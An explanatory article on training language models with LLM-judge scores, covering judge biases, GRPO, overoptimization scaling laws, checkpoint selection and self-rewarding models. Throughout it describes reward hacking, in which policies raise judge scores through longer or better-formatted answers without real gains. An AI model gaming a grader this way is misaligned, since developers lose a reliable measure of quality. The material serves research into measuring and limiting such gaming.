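# LLM-judge scores as a training signal, and how fine-tuned models learn to game them

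## How a model's grade becomes a training signal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. Developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it, or training it further on chosen examples or on a signal of which answers are good. People can supply that signal, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and a copy of it saved during training is called a checkpoint.

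*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to make LLM judging standard practice. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with several thousand votes by experts and the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That is a good result for evaluation, but training on a judge's scores puts far more weight on the cases where the judge is wrong.

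### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised instruction fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with reference answers and train the policy to reproduce those answers token by token. At each position the policy assigns a probability p to the next token of the reference answer, and the loss is the average of −log p over all positions. If the policy gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 2, which represents the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Validation loss is the loss on reference answers kept out of training.

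This validation loss is computed without the policy writing anything, whereas a judge reads the policy's own answers. The loss measures how well the policy predicts someone else's wording, so a correct answer phrased differently from the reference earns no credit, and imitating a reference answer with one wrong number in it would add almost nothing to the loss. Validation loss can therefore improve without the policy's own answers improving, and vice versa.

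### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge gives a single answer a score. A prompt for one might run:

> Below are a question and an answer to it. Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness. Do not give credit for length. Explain your rating in one sentence, then write the number alone on the last line. Question: {question} Answer: {answer}

The judge can instead compare two answers and pick the better one. Zheng and colleagues noted that scores can miss small differences between answers and shift when the judge model changes, while comparisons become unwieldy with many candidates because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The third form is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, such as "names the correct drug" and "warns about the interaction", which the judge checks one by one.

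A verifier is a judge that gives only a yes or no, based on a reference answer or a single criterion. The reference answer matters a lot. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution to compare with. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it.

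The judge's comparisons yield a win rate, the share of prompts on which it prefers the policy's answer to a fixed baseline model's. On AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, a model could raise its win rate by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

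The length-controlled win rate is still an estimate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression behind it needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the length the instructions asked for.

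Length is one of four biases that turn up again and again:

- Judges often favour longer answers. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a rephrased copy of a list already in them, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time and GPT-4 8.7%.
- They favour formatting. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose, and four of them leaned towards markdown by 40 to 76 percentage points, far more than two human annotators did on a sample of the pairs.
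- The order of two answers in the prompt can decide a comparison, although this has faded: GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap only 65% of the time in 2023, while the position bias of Soumik's five judges never exceeded 4 points.
- Judges may favour text in their own style, an effect that Zheng and colleagues suspected but could not establish, and that *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports in judges of combined text and images.

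Judge biases vary across models. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 70B favoured padded answers by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 disfavoured them by 12. Position bias is easy to address by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and recording a tie if the verdicts differ. Format and length biases are harder to correct because the longer or better organised answer is sometimes better.

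### Three uses of a grade

Developers can let a grade steer training in three ways, which differ in how much optimisation pressure they put on the judge.

The lightest use of a judge's grades is choosing among checkpoints. The developer saves copies of the policy during training, has each one answer a set of held-out prompts, and keeps the copy with the best grades. The grades don't affect the training itself, so a flaw in the judge can only lead the developer to choose the wrong copy from a handful of existing ones. Lambert mentions in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training that the team behind the open model Olmo 3 passed over the checkpoints that did best on judged chat benchmarks and released one with better maths, code and reasoning scores.

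Developers can use the judge's grades to choose or label data for another round of fine-tuning. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the judge grades them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the ones that pass. Alternatively, the developer pairs a high-graded answer with a low-graded one and trains the policy to make the first more probable relative to the second, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both methods train the policy towards whatever the judge favours, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

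The most intensive way to use a judge's scores is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the judge grades fresh answers from the current policy at every step and the policy is updated immediately. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematical model, compared rejection sampling from the starting model with rejection sampling from the continually updated policy. The two did about equally well at first, but sampling from the updated policy did clearly better later in training. The grader in that experiment checked whether the final answer was correct, so the improvement was in real accuracy. With a judge that can be fooled, the same loop would keep training the policy on new answers of whatever kind the judge wrongly accepts.

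### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the reinforcement-learning method that many later experiments use, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. Its predecessor, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that an answer earns credit only for beating the estimate. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. One training step goes like this:

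1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write a group of answers to each. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.
2. Have the judge, or some other reward function, score every answer.
3. Convert each score into an advantage, which says how far the answer is above or below its group.
4. Give every token in an answer that answer's advantage, then adjust the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can push these probabilities.
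5. Optionally, add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, leaves it off by default.
6. Repeat with the updated policy.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / s

where r_i is its reward, the mean is taken over the group, and s is the group's sample standard deviation: add up the squared distances from the mean, divide by the group size minus one, and take the square root.

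Suppose a verifier scores a group of eight answers, giving 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is 0.354, so the accepted answer's normalized score is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47. If it accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and s is 0.463, so each accepted answer's normalized score is about 0.54.

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean reward | s | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
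|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Some implementations, such as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), divide by the group size instead, which would change 2.47 to 2.65 and 0.54 to 0.58 but leave the pattern the same. In the last row, every answer has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

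A rare success gets a very large weight in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This seems desirable on a hard prompt if the accepted answer is correct. But the formula uses only rewards, so if the verifier wrongly accepts one answer out of eight and rejects the rest, every token in that answer still gets 2.47. The wrong answer can then influence the update more than any other answer in the batch.

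### Why the printed loss is no guide

The loss that training software prints for GRPO can't be read like the loss in supervised fine-tuning. Each advantage is a distance from the group's mean, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Just before an update, when the old and new probabilities are still equal, the main term of the loss in *DeepSeekMath* is minus the average advantage. That term is therefore zero whether the verifier accepts one of eight answers or seven of them. Any drift penalty then makes up the whole printed loss.

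The loss can be zero while the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weights changed, is not, and it is the gradient that trains the policy. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted a log showing zero loss with nonzero rewards and gradients. Hugging Face's current formula averages over all tokens in the group rather than answer by answer, so longer answers count for more and the loss can move away from zero when accepted and rejected answers differ in length. Even then, the loss doesn't measure whether the answers are good.

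OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on reinforcement learning, says of this family of methods that "the loss function means nothing" and advises watching the average reward instead. When a judge supplies the reward, that is not enough. Manning's textbook chapter *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* recommends reading the reward alongside answer length and accuracy on a separate evaluation, because reward can rise while the model gets worse.

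Answers can grow longer during training for two reasons. The judge may favour long answers, and the original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so it penalises a long rejected answer less per token than a short one. Hugging Face dropped that division for this reason.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the optimised score in ways that do not improve, or even harm, what its designers wanted it to measure. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

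Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so held-out prompts reveal the problem. A policy that has over-optimised a judge gets higher scores from that judge on new prompts too, so holding out more prompts doesn't help if the same judge grades them. Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure that wasn't part of the optimisation, such as known answers, human ratings or a stronger judge.

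*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of the effect in language models. It studied reward models, which are language models trained to output a number predicting which answers people will prefer. Asking people to grade every stage of every run would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy only, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

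The experiments used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the initial policy. For each answer the new policy writes, the answer's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the initial one, and the divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the only change is that the policy now writes a long answer 90% of the time instead of 50%, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n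 and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how fast real quality improves at the start, and β is how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

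Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they were less prone to overoptimization. More training data also helped. A penalty on KL divergence stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL figures can't be compared directly between the two methods.

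Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to policies leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops improving them. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the simplest case. If the proxy is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it partly selects for noise, but the true score should keep rising, only more slowly.

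Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much the proxy's training data matters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

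All this evidence comes from trained reward models, which output only a number, and the exact curves may well not hold for an LLM judge that reads a prompt and explains its verdict. The 2022 experiments also used the gold model as a stand-in for people, so they could not measure any gap between its scores and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues did not think their policies were capable enough to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they expected that the curves might no longer hold once policies could.

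## Choosing a checkpoint: validation loss against a judge's score

A developer who saves copies of a policy, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning has to choose which one to keep. Training usually runs for several epochs, or passes through all the training examples. Validation loss tends to fall at first and then rise as the policy starts to memorise its examples, and in most of machine learning, developers stop training when it rises. This rule works badly for models that write long answers, so several teams have ignored the rise and kept whichever checkpoint wrote the best answers, often with a language model as the judge.

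### One run with fifteen checkpoints

Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) published an unusually complete record of such a choice in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, a paper mainly about making training data. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo extract a list of skills from existing prompts and answers, then write new examples that each combined two skills picked at random. In the recorded run, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 4,000 of these examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch.

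They kept another 100 examples out of training. After every epoch the new checkpoint answered these 100 prompts, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge compared its answers with the reference answers, which GPT-4-Turbo had also written. The rule was to keep the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate. The researchers also computed validation loss on the held-out data and ran all fifteen checkpoints through AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts of its own. These are the results for ten of the fifteen, with length-controlled win rates throughout:

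| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, 100 held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 1.97 | 45.6% | 29.9% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 13 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 29.4% |
| 14 | 2.24 | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

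The judge scored the epoch 11 checkpoint highest, and that checkpoint won 29.77% on AlpacaEval. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 2, whose checkpoint won only 16.5%. From epoch 2 to epoch 11, perplexity rose from 3.3 to 8.9, so the policy became much worse at predicting the reference answers while its win rate nearly doubled. Grading all fifteen checkpoints took only 1,500 comparisons, a little less than twice as many as a single AlpacaEval run.

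AlpacaEval is not an independent check here, because the same judge model graded both sets of prompts. If that judge gives higher scores to a mannerism the policy picked up in later epochs, both win rates would rise. Kaur and colleagues partly tested this by having Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus regrade three of their models. Claude scored the fine-tuned models even higher than GPT-4 did, so the overall gain was not specific to one judge. But the choice between two good models did depend on the judge. GPT-4 put a model trained on 2,000 examples 1.8 points ahead of one trained on 4,000, while Claude put it 5.9 points behind.

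The fine-tuning changed scores very little on tests with answer keys. The chosen model scored 58.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 58.6% for the original Mistral model, and 36.5% against 38.0% on grade-school maths problems. It had apparently learned little beyond how to give answers that judges prefer. Kaur and colleagues warn that "our results look stronger on paper than they actually are", because a model with a 50% win rate against a leading model can still give far too many bad answers for real use.

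### InstructGPT and LIMA

Choosing a checkpoint by a judge's score goes back at least to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with answers by hired labelers. Validation loss began rising after the first epoch, but reward-model scores and human preference ratings kept improving, a pattern Wu and colleagues had also seen in 2021. OpenAI therefore chose its final supervised model by reward-model score on validation prompts.

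The human ratings matter more here than the reward model's score because they are a reference measure. They rose along with the score, which is good evidence that the extra epochs improved more than the automatic score. The reward model was also a fairly good stand-in for people. Reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time.

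In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem with a much smaller dataset. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. During training, they measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out questions and answers from Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. As training continued, perplexity got worse but the helpfulness grades improved. Unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the worse perplexity, because 400 of the 1,000 training examples also came from Stack Exchange.

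Zhou and colleagues had no automatic measure they trusted, so they picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts. A year later, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used Claude 2 to choose checkpoints, with 253 prompts.

Stopping too early can also distort research on training data. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, found that seven of the ten studies they examined had trained for only three epochs. All ten had fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 examples. In their own tests, with GPT-4o as the judge, 15 epochs gave clearly better models than three. Many published comparisons of datasets may therefore have used undertrained models.

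### How loss and quality can rise together

It seems odd that a model could get worse at predicting good answers and better at writing them. A small example shows how. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, and an early checkpoint gives each of them a probability of 0.5. Its mean loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. A later checkpoint gives each of the first nine tokens a probability of 0.95 but gives the last one only 0.001. Its mean loss is

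(9 × 0.051 + 6.908) / 10 = 0.74

so by this measure it is the worse of the two. But the chance that the early checkpoint writes the first nine tokens exactly as in the reference is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%. For the later checkpoint it is 0.95⁹, or 63%.

The quality of the later checkpoint's answer depends on its tenth and last token. If it writes "fast" where the reference has "quickly", the reader loses nothing. If that token is the dose of a drug, a wrong dose could be dangerous, but the loss is still 0.74.

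One token can do this because −log p has no upper limit. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers its loss by 0.64, and raising it further to 1 would lower the loss by another 0.05. Cutting a probability from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 3.9, enough to cancel six improvements from 0.5 to 0.95. Repeated passes over the same few thousand examples make a policy more confident in general, including where its wording differs from the reference. The penalty there keeps growing, but the text may hardly change. If a policy was already going to write "fast" where the reference has "quickly", lowering the probability of "quickly" from 5% to 0.1% doesn't change what it writes.

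This is probably much of what happened in the Mistral run, although average losses alone can't confirm it. But a policy that grows so confident that it puts nearly all its probability on one wording will produce less varied answers. When it is wrong, sampling several answers is then less likely to turn up a right one.

### Where loss is informative

Validation loss has worked better for comparing training datasets than for comparing epochs. Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) used it to select training data in *Instruction Mining*. They fine-tuned 129 copies of Llama-2-7B, each on a different mix of 1,000 examples, and measured each model's loss on 80 prompts with reference answers by GPT-4. They took a lower loss to mean better training data. Measuring every new dataset this way would be slow, so they fitted a formula that predicts the loss from data features that are faster to compute, such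 as a reward model's score and automatic ratings of how natural and coherent the answers are.

They then used the formula and a search over dataset sizes to pick 2,532 of 100,000 examples. The method targeted loss, but the resulting model also did well with GPT-4 as the judge, matching or beating Vicuna-7B, a popular chat model, in 64.67% of comparisons.

The direct evidence that loss tracks judged quality is weaker, because Cao and colleagues compared the two on only three models. They used the prompts of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark on which a judge scores answers out of 10. The base Llama-2 model had a loss of 1.03 and a score of 1.28, Vicuna had 0.87 and 6.17, and Llama-2-Chat had 0.80 and 6.27. Lower loss went with a higher score, but almost any measure would separate a base model from two chat models. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that loss and benchmark scores sometimes move differently.

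Their main experiment avoided the problem with epochs because all 129 models trained for three epochs on the same number of examples, so none had a higher loss just because it had trained for longer. GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the models, and a model that is good at predicting GPT-4's answers is likely to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. The link between validation loss and the judge's score might well be weaker with human-written references.

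Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,070 models for *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, using twelve base models and ten datasets, and compared the gains on a dozen benchmarks. The best predictor they found was the perplexity of the training data under the base model, before any fine-tuning. Data that was already fairly predictable to the base model led to larger gains, and this mattered more than whether the data resembled the benchmark in topic. People often cite the paper in favour of perplexity, but this perplexity is fixed before training begins, so it can help a developer decide what to train on but not when to stop.

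A rising validation loss can also be a warning for a developer who plans to continue with reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), scores after supervised fine-tuning kept improving with more epochs while validation loss climbed, much as in the Mistral run. But the checkpoints with the best scores usually did not produce the best models after reinforcement learning. Validation loss correlated strongly with how much a checkpoint could still gain from that training. The researchers suggest dropping any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another.

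Lack of variety is a plausible cause. GRPO learns from differences between several answers to the same prompt, and an overconfident policy may write nearly the same answer every time. The best checkpoint to release may therefore be a poor one to train further. Log-probabilities can also help determine when to stop in later training.

### What each signal can detect

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, recorded both perplexity and a judge's scores for 48 fine-tuning runs. They wanted to know which simple properties make a training example useful, and tested four, including the example's length and its response ratio (the answer's length divided by the prompt's). For each property, they sorted the examples from low to high, split them into three bins with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each bin.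 They did this for each combination of two base models and two datasets.

At twelve points in each run, they computed validation perplexity and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the policy's answers to 100 validation prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. They did not give the judge the reference answers. They instructed it to accept correct answers however they were worded and not to reward length or polish that the task didn't need.

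Perplexity generally separated the bins for every property except length, with confidence intervals too narrow to see on the graphs. The separation was clearest for response ratio, where the bin with the highest ratios had the lowest perplexity. The judge's ratings separated the bins far less clearly. The high-ratio bin tended to score near the top, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

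Sample size accounts for much of this. The validation set for one of the datasets, Natural Instructions, had about 308,000 examples, while the judge rated answers to 100. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if individual examples varied equally on both measures, the perplexity figure would be about 55 times as precise as the judge's score. Another reason, according to Necula and colleagues, is that the models were still early in training and their answers had not yet moved far apart.

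The overlap doesn't mean that the bins were equally good. All three models in a comparison answered the same 100 prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would remove variation due to prompt difficulty and might reveal differences that separate intervals hide. Each run used a single random seed, so the narrow intervals for perplexity reflect uncertainty about the validation examples, not how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again.

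Loss also tracked correctness more closely in this experiment than it usually does for a chatbot. In Natural Instructions, the median answer was one token long in the two lower response-ratio bins and nine tokens in the top one. If the reference answer is "Yes", the probability that the policy gives to "Yes" is nearly equal to its chance of being right. The reference answers in the Mistral run averaged nearly 400 tokens, and an answer that long can differ from the reference in many harmless ways. Necula and colleagues also cite Harada and colleagues to support their choice of how long to train, but this stretches the cited result, which is about the training data's perplexity before training.

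With training length held fixed, validation loss can reveal very small differences in how well models predict a certain kind of text, but users may not notice those differences. A judge grades what the policy writes, but with 100 prompts its scores can reveal only large differences. For example, when Kaur and colleagues replaced a fifth of their training answers with deliberately sloppy ones, one model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.6% to 0.8%, a drop that would be clear with far fewer than the benchmark's 805 prompts. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 30% and 33%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 3,800 prompts for each checkpoint, assuming independent samples.

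### Picking the best of fifteen noisy scores

Developers who choose by a judge's score usually have far fewer prompts than that, and they look at many checkpoints. This creates an error of its own. Suppose a checkpoint's true win rate, over all the prompts it might ever get, is 30%. On 100 random prompts the measured rate will typically miss the true one by about one standard error:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

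Suppose all fifteen checkpoints have a true win rate of 30%. Their measured scores will still differ, and the developer will keep the checkpoint with the highest score. The highest of fifteen independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint would score around 38%, about 1.74 × 4.6 = 8 points above its true win rate.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts. An easy set of prompts raises every score, so it has little effect on which checkpoint scores highest. If the checkpoints share half of the error variance, the expected excess falls from 8 points to 8 × √0.5, or about 5.7.

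The Mistral run looks a lot like this calculation. From epoch 7 onwards, the AlpacaEval win rates all lay between 28.1% and 30.8%, so the nine checkpoints were about equally good. Their scores on the 100 held-out prompts ranged from 38.5% to 52.8%, with a mean of 44.3%. Epoch 11 scored highest, 8.5 points above that mean, but its AlpacaEval win rate of 29.8% was almost exactly the average of the nine.

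The noise in the scores is especially easy to see in the last three checkpoints. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had fallen almost to zero by then, and validation loss had stopped changing. The three checkpoints were nearly the same model, yet they scored 45.6%, 38.5% and 44.1%.

Even so, the judge's scores were useful. They were noisier than validation loss, but they measured the quality of the model's responses, which validation loss doesn't. They ruled out the weak early checkpoints, and the checkpoint chosen with them was only about 1 point below the best of the fifteen on AlpacaEval. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 14 points below the best.

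The developer can't report the winning score as the model's performance. The checkpoint won partly because those 100 prompts happened to suit it. Having the judge grade the same answers again would not help much, because the prompts would still suit that checkpoint. A fresh set of prompts gives a fair estimate because it wasn't used to choose the checkpoint. Kaur and colleagues used AlpacaEval for this. Zhou and colleagues kept 300 test prompts apart from their 50 development prompts and had a second group of authors write most of them, though they admit that the two groups had been in contact.

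The drop from 52.8% on the held-out prompts to 29.8% on AlpacaEval is much too big for selection error alone to explain. The held-out prompts came from the same process as the training data, so the policy had trained on very similar ones, and AlpacaEval also compared its answers against different ones. A fresh test set should therefore resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. It should also not be used to make later choices. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best AlpacaEval score would be selecting on noise again. With 805 prompts the standard error is 1.6 points, and the best of fifteen equally good checkpoints would look up to 2.8 points too good. New prompts also don't remove a judge's biases.

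The same thing happens when researchers choose training settings. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned models on two datasets, LIMA's and another set of 1,000 examples, under sixteen combinations of settings. LIMA's data looked better than the other set under some combinations and worse under others. They recommend judging each dataset by the best model it can produce. This is fairer than using arbitrary settings, but the highest of sixteen judge scores will tend to be too high. On one benchmark of 180 prompts, a LIMA-trained model with settings they call optimal beat one with baseline settings by 89 wins to 83, with 8 ties. Chance alone could easily produce that margin, and an AI agent that tunes a model over many rounds, always keeping the highest scorer, can end up relying on margins that small in every round.

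## Self-Rewarding Language Models: repeated tuning rounds on the model's own grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, researchers at Meta and New York University had a model grade its own answers and then trained it using those grades, so each round of training also changed the judge. They hoped to remove a bottleneck, because a judge trained once on human preferences and then frozen can't improve along with the model it grades.

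### One round

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had. They counted this supervised stage as round 1. Each later round went like this:

1. Write new prompts, using a few existing ones as examples. To save time, a separate fixed model wrote all of these in advance.
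2. Have the current policy write four answers to each prompt.
3. Have the same policy grade every answer out of 5, three times, and average the grades. The scoring prompt adds a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. Pair the answer with the highest grade with the one with the lowest, and drop the prompt if the grades are equal.
5. Train the policy on these pairs, then repeat with the new policy.

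The training method in step 5 is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO compares the policy π with a reference copy π_ref, usually the policy as it was at the start of the round. It computes a margin

m = β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ]

and minimises the loss

L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

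The margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The constant β, 0.1 in this experiment, controls how far the policy has to move to get a given margin. At the start of training, the margin m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the chosen answer becomes 148 times as probable and the rejected one 1/148 as probable, the two logarithms differ by 10, so m is 1 and the loss is 0.31.

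The loss uses only which answer got the higher grade, so a pair graded 4.7 and 4.3 initially counts as much as a pair graded 5 and 1. If two answers are about equally good, a slight bias in the judge can decide which one gets the higher grade, and the policy then trains on that pair with the same initial weight as one with a clear difference in quality.

### Win rate and length

The researchers measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also used answers from an existing dataset to check how often the policy's grades ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

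| Round | Win rate | Average length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. The paper came out before length-controlled win rates existed, and it acknowledges that length may have contributed. Later rounds also had a larger advantage over a baseline in a blind human comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the researchers, and people may favour long answers too. On tests with answer keys, the model's scores fell slightly from round 1 to round 3, from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school maths and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions.

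A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), gives a rough idea of how much length could matter. It repeated self-rewarding with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tried several ways of choosing pairs in the fourth round. Choosing by grade alone gave answers of 2,063 characters and a raw win rate of 36.1%. A rule that strongly favoured shorter answers gave answers 257 characters shorter (1,806) and a raw win rate about 4 points lower (32.0%), but a length-controlled win rate about a point higher.

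In the original run, answers grew by 1,460 characters and the win rate rose by 10.5 points. The models differ and the effect of length surely isn't linear, so this comparison can't show what percentage of the original gain came from length. But length could plausibly explain most or even all of it.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding* mainly aimed to improve the model's grading. The model wrote several judgments of the same answer, compared them in pairs, and picked the more accurate judgment in each pair. The researchers used DPO to train the model on good and bad judgments as well as good and bad answers. They trained the judging only in the first two of four rounds.

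They also controlled length when choosing pairs. They used the shortest of the answers graded close to the best as the preferred answer, and the longest of those graded close to the worst as the rejected one. A parameter ρ set what counted as close, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst grades. With grades from 3 to 5 and ρ = 0.1, for example, an answer needed at least 4.8 to count as close to the best.

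They ran ordinary self-rewarding with length control for comparison. These are the AlpacaEval results, with length-controlled (LC) win rates first:

| Round | Self-rewarding: LC / raw win rate | Length | Meta-Rewarding: LC / raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% / 25.1% | 1,943 | 25.5% / 25.1% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% / 27.1% | 1,983 | 27.9% / 27.6% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% / 29.8% | 1,940 | 32.7% / 33.3% | 2,001 |
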